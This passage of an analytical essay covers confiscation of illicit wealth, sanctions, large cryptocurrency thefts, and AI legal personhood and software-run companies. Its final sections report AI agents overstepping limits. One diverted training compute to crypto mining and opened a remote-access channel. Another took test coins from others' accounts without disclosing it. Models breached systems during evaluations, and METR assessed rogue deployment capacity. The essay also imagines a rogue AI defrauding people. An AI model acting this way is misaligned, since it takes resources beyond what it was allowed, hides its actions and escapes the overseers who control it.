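Hajiyeva's husband had lost his government's protection, and a court in his own country had already convicted him. Nazarbayeva's family still had influence in Kazakhstan, and nobody there was going to send London evidence against her. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the order working best against people whose own rulers have already abandoned them, since it depends on evidence from abroad.

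### How much criminal money states confiscate

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in a 2016 study that member states had frozen 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, or about €1.2 billion a year. In 2023 it estimated that authorities recover less than 2% of the yearly proceeds of organised crime.

Nobody knows the total that criminals earn, so these percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They also don't measure how much criminals keep, since a drug dealer has to pay his suppliers and spends much of what is left. The totals come mainly from markets such as drugs and fraud, which tells us little about someone who bought an oil company through a rigged auction. The share confiscated from such owners is probably lower, because they usually have legal title and better lawyers. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion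 that most criminal income escapes confiscation.

Court files cover only owners whom a government pursued, so counting Abramovich, Khan and Hajiyeva would not show how much risk an ordinary holder of an illicit fortune faces abroad. Sanctions lists are also biased because they depend on political events. The EU list now covers more than 3,000 people and companies because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and most of the Russians on it held their money in Europe undisturbed until the full-scale invasion in 2022.

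### Bidzina Ivanishvili

Some owners' fortunes are at greater risk abroad than at home. Bidzina Ivanishvili made billions in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s and took his fortune back to Georgia. He founded the party Georgian Dream, which won the 2012 election, and served as prime minister for a year. He has held no government post since, but Georgians widely believe he runs the country. No court has found that he acquired his wealth illegally.

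Foreign courts treated Ivanishvili like any other rich client. In 2023 a Singapore court ordered a Credit Suisse subsidiary to pay him $926 million, a sum it later reduced, for heavy losses caused by a dishonest adviser at the bank. In December 2024, after Georgian police had violently broken up protests against the government's decision to suspend talks on joining the EU, the US State Department sanctioned him for undermining Georgia's democracy for Russia's benefit. As with the EU's sanctions on Abramovich, the stated reason was unrelated to how he got rich.

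The sanctions cut him off from American banks and from the many others that avoid anyone on an American list, but his party stayed in power. Earlier in 2024, Georgia's parliament had passed a law that let owners bring offshore assets into the country tax-free, and critics suspected it was meant for him. He kept control and title, and he has as much political tolerance as an owner can have because he largely decides what the government tolerates, but he lost many of his counterparties.

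### Whether a freeze without a trial is fair

The strongest complaint about these measures is that a government can freeze everything someone owns for years without charging him with a crime. In April 2026 Abramovich applied to the European Court of Human Rights, claiming that the Jersey investigation violates his rights to a fair trial and to privacy (Hardy, 2026, *Roman Abramovich heads to European Court of Human Rights*). His lawyers say that Jersey welcomed his assets until Russian investment became "politically inconvenient" (Bailey, 2026, *Abramovich lawyers renew claim Jersey investigation is politically motivated*).

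They have a point about Jersey's welcome, since he acquired Sibneft in 1995 and its origin was no secret. But officials who failed to ask questions in 2005 still had the power to ask them in 2022. The unlawful warrants and the lack of any charge after four years are better arguments.

Courts have mostly held that a freeze is not a punishment. The General Court accepted that the EU's measures restrict the rights of Abramovich, who as a Portuguese citizen may normally travel anywhere in the union. It upheld them because the law defines them clearly, allows exceptions and provides for periodic reviews, and because they serve the aim of a peaceful settlement in Ukraine. Two weeks later, as part of the bargain over Fridman and Usmanov, EU governments extended the interval between renewals from six months to three years. The longer interval weakens the court's reliance on periodic reviews, as a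 future claimant will presumably argue.

Britain's Supreme Court considered the same problem in July 2025, in a case brought by Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and longtime associate of Abramovich. It upheld the freeze on his assets by four votes to one. The majority thought that ministers were better placed than judges to decide what would put pressure on Russia, and that a sanction that achieves little alone can still be useful as part of a larger effort. Lord Leggatt dissented because he could not see how freezing Shvidler's assets would influence the Kremlin, and he thought the loss of liberty was far too great for so slight a benefit. The majority's reasoning is hard to refute in any single case, because one owner's contribution to the pressure will always be too small to measure.

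States that confiscate property without a conviction face a different objection, that they are punishing people for crimes nobody has proved. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument in *Gogitidze v Georgia* (2015), after Georgia took a former official's property because he could not show how he had paid for it. The judges regarded the proceedings as civil, so the state could ask him to explain his wealth without presuming him guilty of a crime.

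Jersey passed a similar law in 2018 and used it against Jeremiah Useni, a Nigerian general and former minister. He asked to pay for his defence with the money the island was trying to take from him, and the courts refused (Government of Jersey, 2022). The money was never his to spend on lawyers if it was tainted, but the refusal also meant he had to prove it was clean without using any of it.

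## What became of large illicit holdings of cryptocurrency

The freeze on the Chelsea money works because Barclays holds the account and obeys the government. An owner of bitcoin does not need a bank. His coins are recorded at an address on a public ledger, and each address has a private key, a secret code that works like a password. Only the holder of the key can authorise a transfer from that address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025). The network checks only the key, so the holder can be a person, a company or a piece of software, and a thief who has the key can transfer the coins just as the owner could.

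Cryptocurrency has legal owners, even though no registry lists who owns each bitcoin address the way a land registry does for houses. A thief who has the key controls the coins without legally owning them, so large illicit holdings are a good test of how much a holder can do with control alone.

The table compares four large cases. Changpeng Zhao admitted a compliance offence at his company, Binance, an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. His case did not involve theft.

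| Case | Sum taken | Time held | Share spent or converted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex theft, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoin, then worth $71 million | Five and a half years | About 21% had left the thief's wallet | The thief went to prison, and the US government seized most of the coins |
| Chen Zhi of Prince Group | 127,271 bitcoin, allegedly the proceeds of fraud, worth about $15 billion in October 2025 | Until December 2020 (start unclear) | Unknown | Somebody took the coins from him, and the US government now has them |
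| Bybit theft, 2025 | About $1.5 billion, mostly in the currency ether | Since February 2025 | More than 80% exchanged for bitcoin within a month | Less than 4% frozen after two months |
| Changpeng Zhao of Binance | Nothing | Owner since 2017 | Does not apply (he kept his shares) | Four months in prison, then a pardon |

### Holding coins without spending them

Ilya Lichtenstein broke into the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016 and transferred bitcoin to a wallet he controlled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*. When federal agents arrested him and his wife, Heather Morgan, in Manhattan in February 2022, the stolen coins were worth $4.5 billion, Fortune (2022) reported. The price of a bitcoin had risen from about $590 on the day of the theft to about $37,600. Only about 25,000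 of the coins had left his wallet by then, according to SC Magazine.

Lichtenstein may have kept the rest because he could not spend it without attracting attention, or because he could see the price rising. The two explanations are hard to separate, since an honest investor who expected the same rise would also have waited. *Bitfinex hacker Ilya Lichtenstein was sentenced to 5 years in prison* (Paganini, 2024) reports his lawyer's claim that the authorities recovered over 96% of the stolen funds with Lichtenstein's help, most of them unspent. An expert for Bitfinex traced about 109,700 of the forfeited coins directly to the theft, or 92% of the coins stolen. The lawyer's figure may be higher because it also counts property that the couple bought with stolen coins.

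The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that prosecutors never charged Lichtenstein with the theft, because the limitation period had run out. But he and Morgan kept conspiring to launder the coins until their arrest, and both pleaded guilty to that conspiracy in 2023. The expired limitation period gave him no right to the money. He received a five-year sentence in November 2024 and announced his early release on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

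Zhimin Qian, who ran investment frauds in China from 2014 to 2017, also found it easier to keep bitcoin than to use it. She put part of the proceeds into bitcoin, fled when the Chinese police began making arrests, and reached London on a passport in another name. The police there became interested in her after she tried to buy expensive houses, according to *61 000 BTC на £3,8 млрд* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian financial news site Minfin. In 2018 they searched her rented home and a safe deposit box and took the devices and keys that controlled more than 61,000 bitcoin. In November 2025 a British court sentenced her to 11 years and eight months in prison for money laundering.

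### How Chen Zhi lost his coins

Chen Zhi came much closer than Lichtenstein or Qian to holding a fortune openly. He ran a small internet café in Fujian, China, before moving to Cambodia in 2011 to deal in property. He became a Cambodian citizen in 2014 and founded Prince Group a year later, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin*, a Vietnamese report. The group grew to more than 100 businesses, including hotels, shops and a bank, in over 30 countries. Chen advised Prime Minister Hun Sen and then his son and successor, Hun Manet, and held an honorary title that Cambodia gives to large donors.

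American prosecutors allege that the group made its largest profits from fraud. They say Prince Group held trafficked workers in guarded compounds and forced them to win strangers' trust online and talk them into fake investments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* also alleges that Chen and his executives paid bribes and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away. They allegedly spent some of the proceeds on yachts, private jets and a Picasso from a New York auction house. Chen denies all the charges.

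If the allegations are true, Chen could spend so openly because he chaired a conglomerate with its own bank. The bitcoin had little to do with his open spending. Prosecutors say he kept it separately, in 25 wallets whose keys he held himself.

On 29 December 2020, somebody emptied the wallets of LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Prince Group, in about two hours, taking coins then worth $3.5 billion. VnExpress reports that Chen and his company sent the thief about 1,500 messages through the bitcoin ledger, offering a reward for the coins' return, and got no answer.

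The coins didn't move until June 2024, when someone transferred them to new wallets. In October 2025 the US government indicted Chen, disclosed that it had about 127,271 bitcoin, and filed the largest forfeiture suit in its history. The government has never explained how it got the coins. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of the original hack, while others suspect a thief inside LuBian or a hacker who handed the coins over, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

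Chen's political protection ended soon after the indictment. Cambodia revoked his citizenship and extradited him to China in January 2026. He had been without the coins for nearly five years when the United States revealed where they were. His lawyers are now claiming them on his behalf in a Brooklyn court. They argue that prosecutors have failed to link the bitcoin to any crime and must say how they obtained it. The prosecutors reply that Chen has no standing to object.

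### Thefts by North Korea

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest publicly reported cryptocurrency theft until then. Within a week the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit borrowed to cover the loss, so its customers could still withdraw their money. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that the thieves had exchanged more than 80% of the stolen ether for bitcoin within a month. By April, he said, less than 4% of the stolen funds were frozen and investigators had lost track of more than a quarter. No court has tested the company's figures. The thieves still had to find someone who would give them dollars or goods for the bitcoin.

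A government that steals needs respectability less than Chen did. North Korea's rulers do not have to fear their own police and have no use for a seat on a museum board, but they do need people to trade with.

In late October 2026 North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. By some time in November, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of it, nearly half, according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. The government has since sued for $1.1 billion of this money, held in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar). The American company Circle issues USDC and can block the coins at any address, even if a thief has the key, which nobody can do with bitcoin or ether.

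This probably explains part of the difference between 4% and nearly half. The Secret Service also says it began freezing stolen funds within minutes, and investigators had gained plenty of practice from a year and a half of further thefts. A thief who steals stablecoins has less control over them than he seems to, because he depends on the issuer much as Abramovich depends on Barclays.

Hindustan Times' *They Lost Their Money to Scammers* reports that US agents have sometimes persuaded foreign cryptocurrency issuers and exchanges to give up coins that no American court could have ordered them to surrender. Seizures are still only a small part of the tens of billions of dollars that Americans lose to scammers every year.

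### Changpeng Zhao's pardon

Zhao founded Binance in 2017 and built it into the world's largest exchange. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking rules on money laundering, licensing and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He paid a fine of $50 million, resigned as chief executive and spent four months in custody in 2024.

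Changpeng Zhao kept his shares in Binance, which make up most of his very large fortune. The criminal case was about how the company checked its customers. Prosecutors didn't claim that he had stolen the business or the money in it, and his title to the company was never in doubt. Critics can still argue that Binance grew faster because it ignored the rules, which would mean that some of his wealth came from improper conduct.

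President Donald Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House presented him as a victim of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed to Binance's dealings with a cryptocurrency business partly owned by Trump's family. Zhao's lawyer has denied that his client bought the pardon.

The pardon was valuable to Zhao because a criminal record can put off the regulators and banks that an exchange depends on. A pardon would have been worth much less to Lichtenstein, since the coins would still have belonged to the people he took them from.

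### Who owns the coins after a seizure

It has been hard to determine who those people are. The Justice Department at first wanted to return the coins from Lichtenstein's wallet to Bitfinex, and he and Morgan agreed, but some of the exchange's customers objected. After the theft, Bitfinex had spread the loss by cutting every account by about 36%, and had given customers a token for each dollar they lost. Customers could sell the tokens, redeem them for a dollar each, or exchange them for shares in the parent company. The tokens were based on the coins' value in 2016, so customers who took cash missed the enormous rise in price that followed.

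Sixteen claimants, including a former Bitfinex insider, told the court that some of the stolen property was theirs. Their claims to bitcoin add up to roughly 4,300 coins, about 4% of what Bitfinex's expert traced to the theft. Bitfinex answered that the coins had come from wallets it owned and controlled. In April 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly awarded Bitfinex no restitution and left the dispute to a separate proceeding, in which each claimant must prove a legal interest in the coins. Even before the theft, Bitfinex may have held the keys to coins that legally belonged to its customers.

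Qian's victims face a similar difficulty, with far more money at stake. On 12 October 2026 Mr Justice Turner ruled in the High Court in London that Chinese law decides whether they have rights in her bitcoin. The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026) reports that they must show that the coins themselves belong to them, not just that the fraudsters owe them money.

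English law may let fraud victims claim whatever the fraudster bought with their money, including any increase in its value, and these coins have risen about 200-fold. Under Chinese law, the victims might get back only what they invested, with interest. The British government could then end up with most of the bitcoin, which is worth around £3.8 billion, since British prosecutors put the losses at about £600 million. About 16,000 victims have joined the case, and their lead law firm is pursuing an appeal.

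Dozens of parties are claiming the Prince Group coins. They include families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks, who hold judgments against Iran for more than $671 million and argue that LuBian was an arm of the Iranian state (Protos' *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool*). Prosecutors call the Iranian connection tenuous. By March 2026 a fall in the price of bitcoin had cut the coins' value to about $9 billion.

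Governments can also seize coins without knowing who controls them. After US agents took $225 million in an operation against an alleged scam compound in the Philippines, Infiniweb Technology, an online gaming company, told a court that it owned the wallets and that they had nothing to do with the scam. Several hundred victims have also filed claims. One of them, Nivie Kaul, had lost more than $8 million and had persuaded a Turkish court to order the seizure of one of the wallets before US agents took it.

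### Thefts that nobody has solved

These cases have court files because someone found the thief, the coins or both. The U.S. Department of Justice was able to recover more than $680,000 stolen from the cryptocurrency company SafeMoon without ever identifying the thief, because a civil forfeiture suit is against the property and needs no defendant. If investigators find neither the thief nor the coins, no forfeiture case begins, and the public may not even learn of the theft. The theft from LuBian went unreported for years, although the coins taken were worth more than twice what Bybit lost.

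Nobody knows what became of the thieves in unsolved cases. Some have probably lost their keys or died, and others may be waiting, as Lichtenstein did, with coins they have never tried to spend. Neither group has made an illicit fortune respectable. But a thief who sold his coins years ago could now pass for one of the many people who got rich honestly by buying bitcoin early, and he would not appear in any of these records.

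## Whether the law lets an AI system own property

Software that has the right key can transfer bitcoin, but a court will not treat the software as the owner of the coins. An owner needs legal personhood, which AI systems do not have under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). No other major legal system seems to treat an AI as an owner either.

A legal person need not be human. Companies own property, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to act for it. A legislature could do the same for a computer program. Also in 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might get a similar status as "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, but the EU never made this law.

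### American bans on AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The law also denied personhood to environmental features, animals and inanimate objects, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026)), and it had become law by September.

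Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood, but it had not become law by September 2026. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has invoked the religious doctrine that God made only humans in his image. The Ohio bill and recent ones in Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from specific activities, such as owning property or holding corporate office.

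These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. A legislature can repeal them, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it describes them as closing the question permanently. The wording may also leave gaps. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", but a company fits none of these definitions and can still own property. AI Frontiers nevertheless describes all four laws as broad bans on AI holding rights.

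Supporters of the bans fear that companies would avoid paying for harm by blaming their software. They also have reason to worry that a powerful AI could use property rights to build up wealth at everyone else's expense, especially if it can make copies of itself. AI Frontiers concedes both points but considers the bans premature, because an AI that owned something would have something to lose if it broke the law. It also notes that the bans don't settle whether software may run a company.

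### Companies with nobody in charge

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give software most of an owner's powers without changing the law. An ordinary American corporation is poorly suited to this because states such as Delaware require its directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement.

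Suppose a programmer sets up an LLC, transfers $100,000 to it and writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She then resigns as its only member. The company still owns the money and can sign contracts and sue. The program owns nothing, but no human has the authority to overrule it. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that in some states the agreement can override this rule. In another version, two companies own each other, so each always has a member.

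Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. The software could also trade under the company's name, so customers need not know they were dealing with a program. He doubted that any one government could stop such companies, since they can move their registration abroad and governments often don't know who controls them. The shell-company experiments support him on the last point. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew on this work in *Human Indignity* (2018) to warn that AI systems could gain legal personhood in practice through existing company law.

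A company without members would avoid one of the cement director's problems, because no cousin would hold the papers and be able to shut the AI out. But the company would also have no human to show a passport at the bank.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes. The 90-day rule presumably exists to give a company time to find a new member after the last one dies or leaves, and a judge may be reluctant to let a company use it to go without members forever. No court seems to have decided the point. Even if Bayern is right, a rogue AI would need a human accomplice or a false identity to set the company up, and a court could dissolve the company if it found fraud.

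### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to recognise software-run companies openly. President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Several legal experts told CNA that no other country had such a category (*Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*). The bill calls them automated companies, and they would do business through algorithms or AI agents, need no employees for their ordinary operations and carry the word "Automatizada" in their names. The rights, duties and assets would belong to the company and not to the software, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

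Press accounts differ on how much the original bill let software do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. But computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that AI agents could sit on the board in place of people. According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the liability article stated only that the company would pay for damage from its own assets.

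In the Senate, a judge and a prosecutor criticized that article, warning that without an identifiable human the law has nobody to hold responsible for a fraud or a fraudulent bankruptcy (Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*). Their objection is stronger for crimes than for debts, because any company can pay damages but software can't be imprisoned. The country's main industrial association asked senators to drop automated companies from the bill. In August the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that the bloc would amend the bill to require that identifiable humans answer for each company.

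Congress does not seem to have voted on the bill. It is not among the eleven items on the December 2026 agenda (Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026)), and legislators may not take up anything else that month, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026).

### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs*, an American proposal published by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib in March 2026, would let AI systems run a company that a human still owns. It starts from the difficulty of finding out which AI did something. In its invented example, a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems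 no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who should be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity picks out a particular AI agent with lasting goals, so that a court can penalize the right one. They consider thick identity necessary because agents will increasingly act without telling anyone, and fining an owner who couldn't have known will not change what the agent does.

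One proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans must own it. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to sign small contracts but not to borrow. An action legally counts as the company's only if it bears the certificate.

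The certificate leads directly to the human owner, who is responsible for harm he could reasonably have prevented. Thick identity is supposed to develop gradually. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp owns both. An AI manager therefore has a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals, since others might spend the money on something else. Managers that share control carelessly will lose their resources and drop out. In time, each A-corp should behave like a single agent that avoids fines because they leave it with less to spend.

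Nobody has tested whether AI systems would respond this way. It is also unclear how the scheme would work where it is most needed. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible human or organisation, perhaps because the developer has died or is in North Korea. An A-corp needs an owner on record, and such an agent has none. Even if the agent gets a company, the mix of software, instructions and memory that made a decision may no longer exist by the time a penalty is imposed.

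Pearson explores a system in which these agents would have to register and deposit money that courts could seize. Computing providers and other businesses would refuse to serve an agent without credentials, much as states may treat a ship without a nationality as presumptively unlawful. An agent could evade this by using stolen credentials, running on its own hardware, or paying a human to open an account, so the rules would mainly constrain agents that were already law-abiding. The deposit also has to be large enough, because a court can't take more than $10 from someone who owns only $10.

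An agent would already need money from outside the system to pay the deposit. Pearson expects most agents to register anyway, because wealth outside the legal system is hard to use for buying property or enforcing contracts. An agent with stolen money would have the same reason to register. Unless the registrar asked for the source of the deposit and could verify it, registration would give the agent an openly held account funded with stolen money.

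### When no human is the beneficial owner

Rules against money laundering assume that somebody can answer such questions. The beneficial owner is by definition a human being. In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, Knobel asks who that would be when software makes the decisions. He works for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy.

Some cases are easy. If a man uses AI to invent a false identity and registers a company under it, he still controls the company, and the false identity is a new kind of front man. He also controls a program he writes to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, because it follows his instructions. If two companies own each other and no human owner is apparent, investigators can look for whoever manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts.

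The answer is less clear when a founder sets up a company and lets an AI run it in ways that even the AI's developers can't predict. The founder owns the company, so the law could count him as the beneficial owner even though he doesn't control it. In Knobel's hardest case, someone asks a freely available AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to create companies. The person who made the request may own no part of them.

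Knobel proposes that the definition include any human who benefits from the company, particularly one who gets money from it. At least one human would then be liable for harm, and registers would need to record bank accounts and payments as well as passports. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends.

This would work well against a person who hides behind software and collects the profits, but it would do little about a rogue AI that spent all its income on computing power and other ordinary bills. The data centre would benefit from the AI's custom, but a landlord also benefits from a tenant's business without being its beneficial owner. The definition would have to distinguish profits from payment for goods and services, and the AI's company might then have no beneficial owner.

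### Coins in an agent's wallet

An AI agent can hold cryptocurrency without a company. Commentators disagree about whether an agent that controls a wallet's private key owns the coins in it. Some argue that it does for practical purposes, since it can spend the money and nobody else can. They think courts should accept this, especially if the developer is unknown or bankrupt and the agent pays for its own computing.

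Others compare the coins to a suitcase of cash left at the bottom of a lake. The lake doesn't own the money, and someone will retrieve the suitcase if it can be reached. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, may also send the money to a wallet, and nobody asks whether the program owns it. On this view, when an agent steals for an unknown developer, the theft is just an unsolved crime.

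The reply is that an AI agent, unlike a lake, can transfer the money, so victims would get it back if they could sue the agent and it obeyed the judgment.

The first group is right about control, and the second is right about title. The argument about victims is weaker than it looks, because a court can deal with stolen property without a defendant, as the SafeMoon case showed. A judgment against an agent would help the victims further only if the agent obeyed court orders, and an agent that obeyed them could return the coins without being a legal person. If the agent refused, the victims would still need the key, or an issuer such as Circle that can block the coins.

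A chatbot called Truth Terminal has come close to having its own money. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set it up on the social network X in 2024, and that July the American investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October someone else created a cryptocurrency based on the chatbot's running jokes. Truth Terminal promoted it, and admirers sent coins to the chatbot's wallet. The coins were soon worth more than $1 million, and newspapers called Truth Terminal an AI millionaire.

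But the chatbot depends on Ayrey, who chose which of its posts to publish and controlled the wallet. Since the chatbot could not own anything, the coins presumably belonged to him or to an organisation he had set up. Andreessen might have wanted the chatbot to benefit, but a trust for a chatbot would probably fail in countries that follow English law, because a private trust generally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it in court. Ayrey has talked about a non-profit that would look after the assets until an AI can own them.

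### What would happen to stolen assets

No court has yet ruled on a case in which an AI stole something and kept it for itself. The table gives the likely results under ordinary property law.

| Arrangement | Who owns assets acquired lawfully | If a court finds that the assets were stolen |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no legal personhood, as now | A human or company behind the AI, if there is one | Victims or the state can claim the assets without suing the AI, but someone must get hold of the key |
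| LLC without members | The company | The company must give them up. If it has already spent them, there may be no human to pay |
| Argentine automated company, with the amendment | The company | The company must give them up, and an identifiable human may have to answer for the loss |
| A-corp | The company, which humans own | The company must give them up, and its owner pays if he could reasonably have prevented the theft |
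| AI as a full legal person | The AI | The AI must give them up, as a human thief would |

None of these arrangements would give an AI title to what it stole, just as legal personhood gives human thieves no title to what they steal. The digital certificate in the A-corp proposal would not stop a theft, because the bitcoin network would carry out a transfer of coins made without the certificate even though the transfer would have no legal effect.

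Legal personhood would matter more once time had passed or the assets had changed hands. A company or an AI with personhood could rely on a limitation period against an old claim, and it would not age while the period ran. It could also argue that it had bought the assets in good faith, a defence that depends on what the buyer knew.

Judges have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a trade. In 2017, after a technical fault, software belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether on the Singapore exchange Quoine at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The case depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. In 2020 most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because his software followed fixed rules and had no knowledge of its own.

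That approach is hard to apply to an AI whose choices its developers cannot predict, and even harder if nobody knows who developed it. If a court has no human whose knowledge it can examine, it might treat every such AI buyer as innocent or deny all of them protection. Denying protection seems more likely in countries where buyers have to prove good faith.

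## Whether an AI could come to hold illicit gains openly

A rogue AI would probably find it easier to get money than to be accepted as its owner. Cryptocurrency is an obvious target, since whoever has the key can spend the coins. Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, imagined people asking a superintelligent AI how to make money, and thought stealing everyone's crypto would be a great answer. So far AI systems have taken computing power and some worthless test coins without permission, but no publicly reported incident of 2026 seems to have involved a system keeping wealth for itself.

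### What AI systems have taken so far

The closest case to an AI making money for itself came during the training of ROME, a coding agent, on Alibaba Cloud servers. The firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining, which is computing work that a network rewards with new coins. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), they then matched the times of the alerts with the training logs and found that the agent had started the activity itself. It had diverted chips from its own training to mining and opened a connection through which an outsider could have controlled the server, though nobody had asked it to do these things and its tasks didn't require them.

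The developers call this an instrumental side effect of training. The logs show what the agent did and when, but not what the mining was for. If the agent had been saving for a later purpose, there would probably be coins in a wallet it could reach, but the developers mention only diverted computing power, higher costs and legal risk.

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model in training, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent somebody else's coins. Its task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and run part of it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose coins have no value outside testing. Running it there required a fee in those coins, and OpenAI had given the model none. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model found 362 accounts it could get into, chose one with enough coins and paid the fee. It reasoned that the coins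 were worthless and effectively abandoned, and it did not disclose what it had done.

A human thief might offer the same excuse, because a person can often acquire title to property that its owner has really abandoned. But the model sought the coins only to finish its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* recounts that in July several of the company's models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In that case too, the misconduct began with work people had set.

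This fits a common explanation of why models break rules. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that a problem is solved, and that models tend to look for a way to cheat when the problem is very hard. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that models often take "the path of least resistance in spite of the rules given to them" and then lie about it. A system like that has no use for a fortune once the task is over. It might have a use for one if the task had no natural end or was to make money.

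Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could keep themselves going. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

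METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, so the finding is already dated. The companies could also have quietly withdrawn from the exercise before approving the release of any private information. METR admits withholding some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

An agent hiding inside an AI company uses the company's chips for free, but one outside has to find its own. Governments would probably have more success in stopping it from buying access to chips than in stopping the crimes that paid for that access, because most advanced chips are in large data centres whose operators can ask who the customer is. But many usable chips are in private hands, and some countries would enforce any rules loosely. A concerted effort could probably keep rogue systems away from most of the supply without finding every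 system. They would become easier to find as they grew, because more running copies leave more traces.

So a rogue AI might survive for a long time on a small scale, as Ilya Lichtenstein did with his stolen bitcoin, and still have a strong reason to want to hold its property openly.

### An invented fraud of $100 million

Suppose a company builds an AI system to sell investments, then goes bankrupt, and nobody switches the system off. Over the next year, the system defrauds 5,000 people of $20,000 each. It keeps the $100 million in bitcoin, holds the only keys, and rents computing power without disclosing that it is an AI. Any provider that found out could shut it off, so it plans to buy a data centre and own it openly. It controls the money but lacks legal title, people willing to do business with it, and political tolerance.

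In October 2026 several large American banks were blocking AI agents to which customers had given their passwords. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that the agents were mostly following their users' instructions and were not draining accounts, though some seemed to have gone further, for example by calling a bank with a complaint the customer knew nothing about. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in outside agents was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, thought banks should support agents that customers had authorised, perhaps by letting them view an account but not move money.

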